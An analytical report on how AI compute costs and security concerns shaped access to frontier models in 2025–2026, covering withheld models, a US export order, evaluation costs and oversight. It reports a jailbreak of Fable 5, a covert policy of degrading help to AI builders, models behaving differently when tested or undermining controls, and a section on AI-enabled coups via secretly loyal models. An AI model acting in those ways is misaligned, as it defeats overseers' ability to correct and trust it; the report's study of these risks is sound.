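Cheap processors also made the controls harder to maintain. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a supercomputer because it exceeded a speed limit in the American export rules, and the government then raised the limit.

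### Accelerators and rockets

The largest particle accelerators have remained public. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva cost more than 4 billion Swiss francs to build, and governments provided most of the money. Its main product is published knowledge about what matter is made of, which a private owner couldn't sell for anything close to what the collider cost.

Governments also have spending limits. In 1993, the US Congress cancelled an even larger collider in Texas after spending about $2 billion, because the expected total cost had risen above $11 billion. No government or private buyer would pay that much, so the collider was never finished.

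Smaller particle accelerators are ordinary commercial products. Hospitals earn money by treating cancer patients with them, and chip makers use them to implant atoms in silicon. Drug companies also buy hours at large public accelerators, without paying for the whole machine, to study the structure of proteins with intense X-rays.

Space launch began with governments, which built rockets for weapons and national prestige. But communications satellites could earn money, and the telephone company AT&T paid NASA to launch one, Telstar, in 1962. The European company Arianespace began selling launches commercially in the 1980s. SpaceX later cut the cost of launches by reusing its boosters, and it sells owners of small satellites a place on a shared rocket. Public money helped create this private market, since NASA paid part of the cost of developing SpaceX's Falcon 9.

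### What decides whether private buyers get in

The most important difference between these technologies is whether a private buyer can earn back the cost. Oil companies could with a Cray-1, and satellite operators could with a rocket, but nobody could with the Large Hadron Collider. Private buyers already can with AI models. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and they use the same models for many kinds of work. Some tasks, such as proving theorems, are less likely to earn back their cost, but the model would still be on sale for other work.

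Sharing also gives access to buyers who could never afford the whole machine. Universities could share supercomputers when they had a network and someone to pay for their hours. AI models are easier to share, because customers need only an internet connection and can buy a fraction of a cent's worth of tokens. Processing many customers' requests together, called batching, also makes each customer's tokens cheaper to produce, whereas a scientist using a Cray-1 usually kept others waiting. But sharing can't make a single enormous task affordable, because a customer who needs an answer that takes $10 million of inference still has to pay for all of it.

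How long an early buyer's advantage lasts depends on how fast costs fall. At the TOP500's early rate of growth, a 150-fold performance gap took about eight years to close. If the price of a given AI capability falls five- to tenfold a year, a buyer with 1/150th of the necessary budget would wait only two to three years. But supercomputing growth has slowed since 2008, and AI prices may not keep falling that fast either.

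Demand is also growing much faster this time. *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the world's supply of computing has grown by about 60% a year since the 1970s, which was enough to keep it affordable for most purposes. Capacity for running AI models is growing faster than that, but demand appears to be growing even faster.

The comparison with supercomputers is weakest for buyers who need the best model. A computer that is a quarter as fast can often finish the same simulation in four times the time, so Eni loses less by not owning the fastest machine than you might expect from the ranking. A weaker AI model may never solve a problem that the best one can, however long it runs, so an AI user can lose much more by not having the best model.

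AI developers also have more reason than Cray Research did to keep their best systems for themselves. Cray didn't drill for oil or design aircraft, so it had little to gain by keeping its best machines, but an AI developer can use its best model to improve its next one or to enter its customers' businesses. SpaceX is a closer parallel. It uses most of its launches for its own satellite internet service but still sells launches to competitors.

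An oil company that bought a Cray-1 could keep using it whatever the manufacturer later decided, but a company that rents a closed AI model has access only as long as the developer is willing and allowed to sell it.

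## When top models were withheld, was cost the reason?

Since 2025, developers have withdrawn or held back several leading models. The reasons they gave included expense, fear of hackers and a government order. If cost was the obstacle, a private customer who offered to pay the full serving cost plus a normal profit should have been able to get access.

### GPT-4.5: too expensive to keep

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as its largest and best model for chat. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and warned that it might not keep it in its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The Decoder reported that a million output tokens cost $150, 15 times the price for GPT-4o. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company was "out of GPUs", the chips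 that run its models.

Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July. It explained that a new model, GPT-4.1, was as good or better at many important tasks, cost much less and answered faster. Replying to OpenAI's removal notice (2025) on its developer forum, one programmer wrote that GPT-4.1 suited most applications but was far behind GPT-4.5 in their own tests. Another was sorry to lose GPT-4.5 but had already hesitated to use it because of the price.

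Some private customers therefore lost a model they had been paying for. OpenAI said it had to balance supporting existing abilities with building future models, so running GPT-4.5 used chips that the company wanted for its own research. Probably too few customers would pay enough to justify reserving chips for it. A government could have kept the model running by paying the difference, but there is no sign that any did. OpenAI directed API customers to GPT-4.1, and ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4.5 for almost another year. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 26 June 2026, and the company's *Model Release Notes* list it among older models that few people still used.

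GPT-4.5 was also easier to give up than a model that leads in everything. It did not write out its reasoning before answering, and at launch it solved 36.7% of the problems from a 2024 school mathematics contest, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87.3%. Customers who needed mathematics already had a better choice, which limited what they would pay to keep GPT-4.5. More customers would pay a high price for a model with no substitute.

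### Mythos Preview: two reasons in the draft

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale. The model had no close substitute in cybersecurity. The table shows who had access to it and to the two models that followed, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic's staff |
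| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 40 selected organisations |
| Late April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| Early June | Mythos Preview | More partners in more countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Anyone |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | About 100 American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Anyone |

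Anthropic accidentally left drafts of the announcement in a public data store before making it. In the draft, Anthropic warned that models of this kind would soon let attackers exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could repair them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the company called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was trying to make the model "much more efficient before any general release".

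The draft therefore gave both cost and security as reasons to delay a general release. Anthropic described the documents as early drafts, so they may not reflect why it made its final decision. But they are the best evidence that cost played some part.

Publicly, Anthropic stressed security. According to its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic said it had decided against a general release "largely" because of such abilities. In a footnote, it added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models, did not require the decision. Anthropic was therefore using its own judgement, which commercial considerations could have influenced.

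The selected organisations joined Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software, and could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Notebookcheck reported that Anthropic promised them $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $125 per million output tokens. At that price, the free use would cover 800 billion output tokens if the partners used it only for output. A company desperately short of chips probably wouldn't give away so much, although the partners could spread their use over several months. Other companies couldn't join simply by offering to pay more than $125.

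### Who got Mythos Preview first

Some companies had the model before many government agencies did. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that agencies were still discussing terms for possible access. Relations with Anthropic were poor because the company had refused to let the American military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk.

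Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, was among the organisations with access. Its British counterparts had access through the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had publicly named only 12 of the roughly 40 organisations, so outsiders couldn't tell how many were public bodies.

At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. TNW's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected because they worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model worse for the government. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, was among the officials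 who believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors.

Anthropic denied that this was the problem. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) said, "Compute is not a constraint." Yet the company's computing capacity was clearly under pressure elsewhere. Heavy users of Claude had run into tighter limits in March, and in April Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Amazon for more computing power, citing record demand. Both statements could be true, because more than 100,000 customers were using Claude through Amazon's cloud alone, and Anthropic could have found chips for 70 more organisations by serving some of the others a little less. How much it would have needed depends on how heavily the 70 used the model, which isn't public.

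Of the cases on record, this dispute comes closest to a government claiming a scarce model for itself. But the officials objected to new customers instead of outbidding them, and the companies already in the programme kept their access. The objection also held only briefly. In early June, Anthropic admitted partners from more countries and promised a general release within weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases*.

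Some observers doubted that danger was the real reason for the original limit. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to cynics who regard the company's warnings as marketing, and notes that Anthropic sold a version of the supposedly dangerous model only two months later. That version had new safeguards, however, so it was not quite the model Anthropic had withheld in April.

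### OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity model

OpenAI also limited a cybersecurity model that spring. Although the company preferred to release its models broadly, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to a limited group, through a programme called Daybreak. The model was reputed to be about as capable as Mythos Preview.

Leicht treats Daybreak as another limit imposed for security, and OpenAI's earlier statements are consistent with this view. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it said the model was its first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity ability under its own safety rules.

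Cost is a weak explanation for this case. GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, and the name GPT-5.5-Cyber suggests a version of the same model. If so, each token would cost OpenAI about the same to produce with either version.

### One model, one price, two kinds of access

The best test is Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but only organisations that already had Mythos Preview could use Mythos 5. Cost cannot explain this difference, because the two are the same underlying model and Anthropic charged the same price for both.

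The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests to Fable. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. In the others, Fable customers got practically the same performance as Mythos customers. The limit therefore kept the public from only certain uses of the best model.

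Anthropic also announced a limit that was explicitly about computing power. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, and would then have to buy credits. The company promised to restore Fable 5 to ordinary subscriptions once it had enough capacity. Subscribers could pay to get around this limit, but not to have the cybersecurity classifiers switched off.

A third limit was harder to classify. Anthropic made Fable 5 give worse help to people trying to build powerful AI models and didn't tell them. Goldman (2026) reported that the company abandoned the covert policy a day after launch. Such a limit might slow the spread of dangerous systems, but it would also hinder Anthropic's competitors.

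### The June directive

On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available.

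The order was an export control, a rule that restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, calls it the first known American use of export control powers against a particular frontier model. The order restricted access by nationality, not by whether the user was a state or a company. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users in time, a firm with only American staff could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but a British ministry could not have.

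The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the concern to Amazon researchers who had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack.

Anthropic considered the response excessive. By its account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it had uncovered only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company also argued that no developer could make perfect safeguards, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

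Neither side gave the cost of running the models as a reason. On 13 June, an American bank couldn't have bought access from Anthropic even at ten times the list price.

On 26 June, the government let some users have Mythos 5 back, reportedly about 100 organisations that were partners in Project Glasswing. DeepLearning.AI describes them as government organisations, but Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". For the next few days, only customers the government had approved had the model. This was closer to state control of the best AI than anything high prices have produced, though the approved users apparently included private companies.

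The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, after a general shutdown of 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. Anthropic also added safeguards, which mistakenly sent some routine programming requests to Opus 4.8.

Once the legal limit was gone, the shortage of computing power mattered again. Anthropic planned to let subscribers use only half of their allowance on Fable 5 and to charge them for anything more. After complaints, it extended their full access until 12 July.

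OpenAI's next release also went through the government. DeepLearning.AI reports that officials required a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models before the company released them widely in July. Private customers got access soon after the government did.

### Access by application

Anthropic has since kept Fable public and Mythos restricted. When it launched Mythos 5, it planned to keep adding partners itself and to open "trusted access" programmes that organisations could apply to join. Cybersecurity groups would get a model without the cybersecurity safeguards. A small number of biomedical researchers would get one without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

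These programmes select customers by who they are and what they intend to do. They also require Anthropic to know its customers, and the company keeps records of all Fable and Mythos use for 30 days to investigate attacks. A wealthy applicant with no suitable purpose would presumably be turned down, while a small university laboratory might get in. The American government also influences the selection, since Anthropic said it would expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with officials.

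Governments outside the United States can't count on early access. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, according to a Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American laboratories were becoming protectionist, and Anthropic didn't explain the decision. Cost is an unlikely reason, because testing a model before release takes far less computing power than serving it to the public.

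On its product page for the current version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still says it restricts access because of the risks of making such a capable model generally available.

### Models that nobody outside can use

The leading developers also have stronger models that they haven't released in any form, and they have said little about why. Some delay between internal use and release is normal. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it was unlikely to damage the company's own systems. Outside partners got the model six weeks later, and Fable 5 went on sale to the public 15 weeks after that first internal use.

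While a developer is withholding a model, it may be testing the model, building safeguards, making it cheaper to run or using it for its own research. Outsiders usually can't tell which. They know that serving cost was a concern with Mythos Preview only because Anthropic left a draft publicly accessible. Cost may be part of the reason a developer holds a model back even if the developer doesn't mention it.

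Whatever the reason for withholding a model, the private company that developed it gets to use it first. Governments may get early access for testing, as they did with Mythos Preview, but a few weeks of testing is much less access than the developer has.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

A chip shortage makes it cheaper for a developer to withhold a new model. Suppose a chip earns $12 an hour running the new model and $10 an hour running an older one that customers are already waiting to use. If the developer withholds the new model, it can run the older one on that chip and lose only $2 an hour. If nobody is waiting for the older model, the chip sits idle and the developer loses the full $12, minus a small saving on electricity. A developer that sincerely fears misuse is therefore more likely to act on that fear when chips are scarce.

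A company can also cite security to hide a shortage of computing power. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the spring of 2026, and investors would probably rather hear that a model was too powerful to release than that the company couldn't serve it. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic misrepresented its reasons, but it had a strong interest in being believed when it denied that computing power was a constraint.

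Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict access. Leicht argues that they can't recover the cost of research if competitors distil each new model within six months. He expects them to respond with stricter identity checks and narrower access. Anthropic presents its distillation classifier as a way to stop near-frontier abilities from spreading without safeguards, but it also protects the company's revenue.

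Officials can have mixed motives too. An intelligence agency that secretly knows of unpatched software flaws may want to use them before a model like Mythos helps companies find and fix them. Leicht points out that this gives the agency a reason to delay private access, even for defenders. It could describe the delay as a precaution against misuse.

The conditions for ending a limit can help show why it was imposed. Anthropic tied its limit on Fable 5 subscriptions to capacity, so more chips should end it. The restrictions on Mythos have continued even though Fable, built on the same model, is cheaper than it was in June and on sale to everyone, which suggests the motive is security. This method gives no clear answer for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic both strengthened its safeguards and cut the price by more than half between April and June. A general release in June would be expected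 whether the motive was cost or security.

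## What would cost-limited access mean for oversight and power?

Security worries explain the restrictions of 2026 better than cost does, but rising costs could still leave the most capable systems with very few users. Those users might be governments, the developers themselves or a few rich buyers. Who could find out what they were doing, and stop them if necessary, would depend on who they were.

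### Who could check the users

| | Only governments can pay | Only developers use the best systems fully | A few rich buyers share them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Vote on the budget, but few members see its secret parts | Can pass laws and summon executives | Can question both the buyers and the developer |
| Courts | Can act if someone learns of the use and secrecy law lets the case proceed | Can order a company to hand over records once someone sues | Can do the same, but one side may have a much better system |
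| Regulators | Have little authority over intelligence agencies | Need a law that covers use inside the company | Already supervise banks and drug companies, perhaps with weaker systems |
| Outside researchers | Need official permission | See what the developer shows them | Can test the model if someone pays |
| The press | Relies on leaks and information requests, which security exemptions limit | Relies on leaks and company filings | Can also ask rival buyers |

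A legislature would find it easier to notice that a government was using these systems than to understand how. An agency that spends billions on inference needs a source of funding, but legislators could learn little about the tasks from the total. Someone the agency uses the model to investigate may never find out, in which case they can't sue.

If the developer ran the model on its own servers, it would also see the agency's requests and could refuse some of them. Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of Claude, but it had many other customers. A company whose only customer was the state would find it much harder to refuse.

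Developers already get first use of their own chips. If one of them kept its best model entirely to itself, no customers would see what the model could do or where it failed. Shareholders would see how much the company spent on computing but not what the computing was for. A court can order a company to produce its records, but only after someone suspects enough to bring a case.

Sharing access among a few rich buyers would leave the most people able to raise an alarm, because several organisations would know what the model could do and competitors have a reason to report one another. But these buyers would have an advantage over everyone who has to deal with them. If a multinational spends $1 million on inference to arrange its taxes and the tax authority can spend $100 on checking the return, the authority may miss an error even though it has every legal power it needs.

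### Exclusion by price and exclusion by rule

When the American government suspended access to Fable 5 in June, it issued an order, which a known department later lifted. A company that objected could argue with the officials responsible. But nobody has judged the case of a firm that can't pay $1 million for a task, so it has no criteria to meet, no decision to appeal and no official who must explain the result.

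Exclusion by price is easier to bear in other ways. A price can restrict access without secrecy, unlike the June order. Buyers who can afford access don't have to prove their nationality or purpose. Exclusion by price can also end without anyone's decision if costs fall far enough, whereas a rule lasts until someone repeals it or it expires. Leicht observes that governments aren't usually good at giving up surveillance and enforcement powers.

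Rules can take account of things that a price ignores, such as the purpose for which an applicant wants Mythos.

When a developer charges far more than a task costs to serve, such as $5 million for a task that costs $50,000, its pricing decision works much like a refusal to sell. A competition authority might investigate, but it would need to know the serving cost, which developers don't publish for individual models.

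### Laws that count training compute

Several AI laws identify powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 and also tests the company's revenue. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a model below such a threshold can match the capabilities of one above it by using much more computing at inference.

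His earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the size of the effect:

log₁₀(effective training compute) = log₁₀(actual training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(inference multiplier)

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference scores 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. By the same rule, it would need only 27 times the usual inference to match a model at the European threshold and about 720 times to match one at the Californian threshold. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 720 times the inference costs $7.20.

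The rule is rough. According to the later paper, ten times more inference is worth somewhere between three and ten times more training, and performance often stops improving after a few such increases. Still, regulators can't solve the problem by simply adding inference to the threshold, because a developer can report training compute once, whereas users choose the amount of inference each time they run the model, so the law would have to cover particular uses as well as particular models.

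Ord would keep the thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still need a great deal of training compute. He suggests a lower threshold for models trained to use long inference. Regulators could also rely more on tests of what a model can do when the tester spends heavily on inference. European law already lets officials classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, but SB 53 doesn't.

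Heavy inference also changes what a thief gains by stealing a model's weights. Suppose a model cost $500 million to develop and costs $5 billion a year to run at full commercial scale. A thief running it at that scale saves only about 9% of the first year's total bill. In his first version, Ord concluded that stolen weights would become less valuable. The October paper adds an exception for thieves who care about only a few tasks, such as learning how to make a biological weapon. A thief who spends $100,000 on inference for one such task saves nearly the whole bill, and the stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring.

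Ord saw some benefit in high running costs when a system first reaches human-level performance. Researchers could study its safety, and politicians could see it demonstrated, before it was cheap enough to transform the economy. This assumes that progress comes mainly from longer inference, with the underlying models staying near the level of GPT-5. METR found that models complete many software tasks for a few per cent of human pay, which suggests that the delay before such systems become cheap has been short, at least in programming.

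Access also becomes less equal. Ord quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a person living on the street drink the same Coca-Cola, and that no amount of money can buy a better one. Inference scaling ended a similar equality among users of AI assistants.

Developers could also use heavy inference privately to improve their next model. They would let a model reason at length, train a successor to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at the board game Go this way, though Ord had not seen a laboratory make the method work for language models. The training compute would exceed the European threshold, but Ord says the Act requires oversight only when the company puts the model on the European market. Until then, a developer could greatly improve its best system without any outsider knowing. Ord therefore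 favours requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

### What independent testers spend

Rules based on capabilities require someone to measure those capabilities, and measuring them has not become cheaper as token prices have fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed level or rose in their data, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, the software test, hardly changed, but some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Gundlach and colleagues regard these costs as a burden on small academic groups, and note that private firms such as Artificial Analysis now do much of the benchmarking and publish only part of their data.

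*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compiles the costs of testing AI agents.

| Test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| GAIA, general assistant tasks, one agent | up to $2,829 |
| PaperBench, reproducing 20 research papers, one agent | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine models on nine benchmarks, one run each | $40,000 |
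| PaperBench, six models with three runs each | over $150,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, eight runs each | $320,000 |

The repeated runs are worth paying for because agents are unreliable. On one benchmark, a success rate of 60% on a single run could drop to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Testers also can't save as much money with agents as they could on older question-and-answer benchmarks, where they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the comparable reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

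These amounts are large for a university department or a newspaper but trivial for a frontier developer. Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 was about 30,000 times $320,000. Rising costs would therefore price out many independent testers long before they priced out the organisations that most need testing.

### What a cheap test misses

Testers can also spend too little on a test they can afford. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment that the British institute ran with Irregular, a security company. They gave models cybersecurity tasks and let them work far longer than testers usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in the institute's tests. Models from November 2025 onward could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than normal. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose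 from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the trend continued, 500 million tokens would bring the rate to about 48%. The average attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10, so one with ten times the limit might cost $100. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would therefore miss that a user who spent $100 per attempt would succeed almost half the time.

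The trend may not continue that far, and the experiment covered only cybersecurity. METR's results suggest that some software tasks don't benefit in the same way. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that on a benchmark of web tasks, one agent scored 40% at a cost of $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. But testers can't tell in advance which tasks will benefit from more spending, so they have to pay for the tests to find out.

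Irregular proposes measuring cost-of-pass, or the cost per success, at several budgets. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail. Testing at the budget where the cost per success is lowest is good value for the tester and shows what an economical attacker would do. But it can understate what a ministry or criminal group could achieve against a single target worth millions, because such a user would keep spending well beyond that budget.

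More money doesn't solve every problem with testing. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the June release and still couldn't estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. It would have needed more difficult tasks, which take people time to write and check.

Expensive tests can also give an early warning. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. The capabilities being tested become cheap to run soon afterwards. If costs fall fivefold a year, an attack that costs $1,000 in inference today will cost $40 in two years, when many more people could afford to try it. A government that paid $1,000 to test the attack today would have those two years to prepare.

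### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model from outside has other limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to trouble, which a tester can't learn from the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

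Developers began letting evaluators work inside their companies in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports.

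That is a stronger position than METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but allowed it without redactions.

Even with the new access, an assessor may be unable to publish the evidence it sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have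 to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

OpenAI followed in November, reaching narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can publicly explain the limits they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

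Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

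Evaluators with this kind of access don't have to pay for every token. METR says on its website that several developers have given it access and tokens for its work. This makes expensive tests possible, but it also lets a developer end them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

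Embedded evaluators would help most if developers kept the best systems for themselves, because hardly anyone else could see inside. They would help much less if governments were the main users, because six people at Anthropic can't observe what an intelligence agency does with a model in its own data centre.

### Could a small group use scarce AI to take power?

The greatest concern about oversight is that users might try to escape all checks. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a state. People who attempt coups have always needed help from others. Soldiers may refuse to fire, and officials may refuse orders or warn the public. AI systems that could do their work would remove much of that protection.

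"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state might replace human staff with AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law. Someone at an AI developer might secretly train a model to serve them, and it would stay loyal to them after the army or civil service adopted it. Or a few people might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

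Cost matters most directly when it leads to exclusive access. If only one government could afford the best systems, or only one company had them, nobody else would have equally good tools to detect or resist a plot. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several independent groups to share the most powerful capabilities and watch one another. A market with a few rich buyers would come closer to this than a monopoly held by one government or company, though buyers who were close allies would add little protection.

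The opposing argument is that using expensive AI on a large scale takes a lot of money. Replacing 10,000 officials with models could cost billions of dollars a year. Few groups could raise that much, and even fewer could hide the spending. Leicht similarly expected inference scaling to hinder misuse in the short term, because extortionists and terrorists tend to have little money and the best models would run only in a few large data centres, whose owners have strong reasons not to serve criminals.

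This argument is good for outsiders but weaker for the people who worry Davidson and colleagues, because a president can draw on the public budget and a developer already has the chips. Some decisive tasks may also need fairly little inference. If a plan needed $10 million of inference to find a way into the army's communications, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. A senior employee might be able to disguise that amount as research, though auditors would notice a bill for billions much sooner.

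Leicht and Ord also disagree about how visible large users would be. Leicht thinks a government could control top-quality output by watching a small number of data centres. Ord notes that inference, unlike training, doesn't need one huge site. A user could spread it across many smaller ones, which would weaken data-centre monitoring, chip export controls and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers. How visible a large user would be probably depends on who holds the weights. A closed model runs only where its developer permits, so the developer's records could reveal a large customer even if the work ran at many sites. Someone with an open-weight or stolen model could divide the work among several cloud companies, none of which would see the total.

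Leicht worries about the monitoring itself too. When fewer places can run the best systems, a government can more easily see what everyone asks them, and it can justify looking as a way to prevent misuse. It may keep its monitoring powers even after costs fall and the models spread. Leicht also sees a risk of too little oversight. If legislators exempt open-weight models from safety rules because criminals can't afford to run them, the exemption could still be in force after the models become affordable.

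### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments would be outsiders in all three outcomes. If only states could afford the best systems, the United States and China might be able to pay while most others couldn't. If developers kept the systems to themselves, a foreign parliament could invite their executives to testify but might have no power to compel them. If rich buyers shared the systems, a European drug company could have better AI than the ministry that regulates it.

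How fast frontier costs rise matters greatly to a country of moderate means. Suppose its government budgets $100 million a year for tasks that cost $26.54 each, the average for Claude Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis's tests. That buys about 3.8 million tasks. The MIT estimates of growth in the cost of record results range from threefold to 18-fold a year. After two years, the same budget would cover about 419,000 tasks with the best model of the day at the lower rate, but fewer than 12,000 at the higher rate, which is enough for a few urgent investigations but not for routine public services.

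Leicht expects countries to divide into those with frontier access and those without. The first group would have better public services, more economic opportunity and security agencies that could defend against the newest attacks. He points to earlier industrial revolutions, in which unequal gains contributed to mass migration, revived old conflicts and destabilised democracies. The US government could also use access as a bargaining tool, as it has used intelligence and technology deals in trade disputes, so a country could lose access to a model even if it could pay for it.

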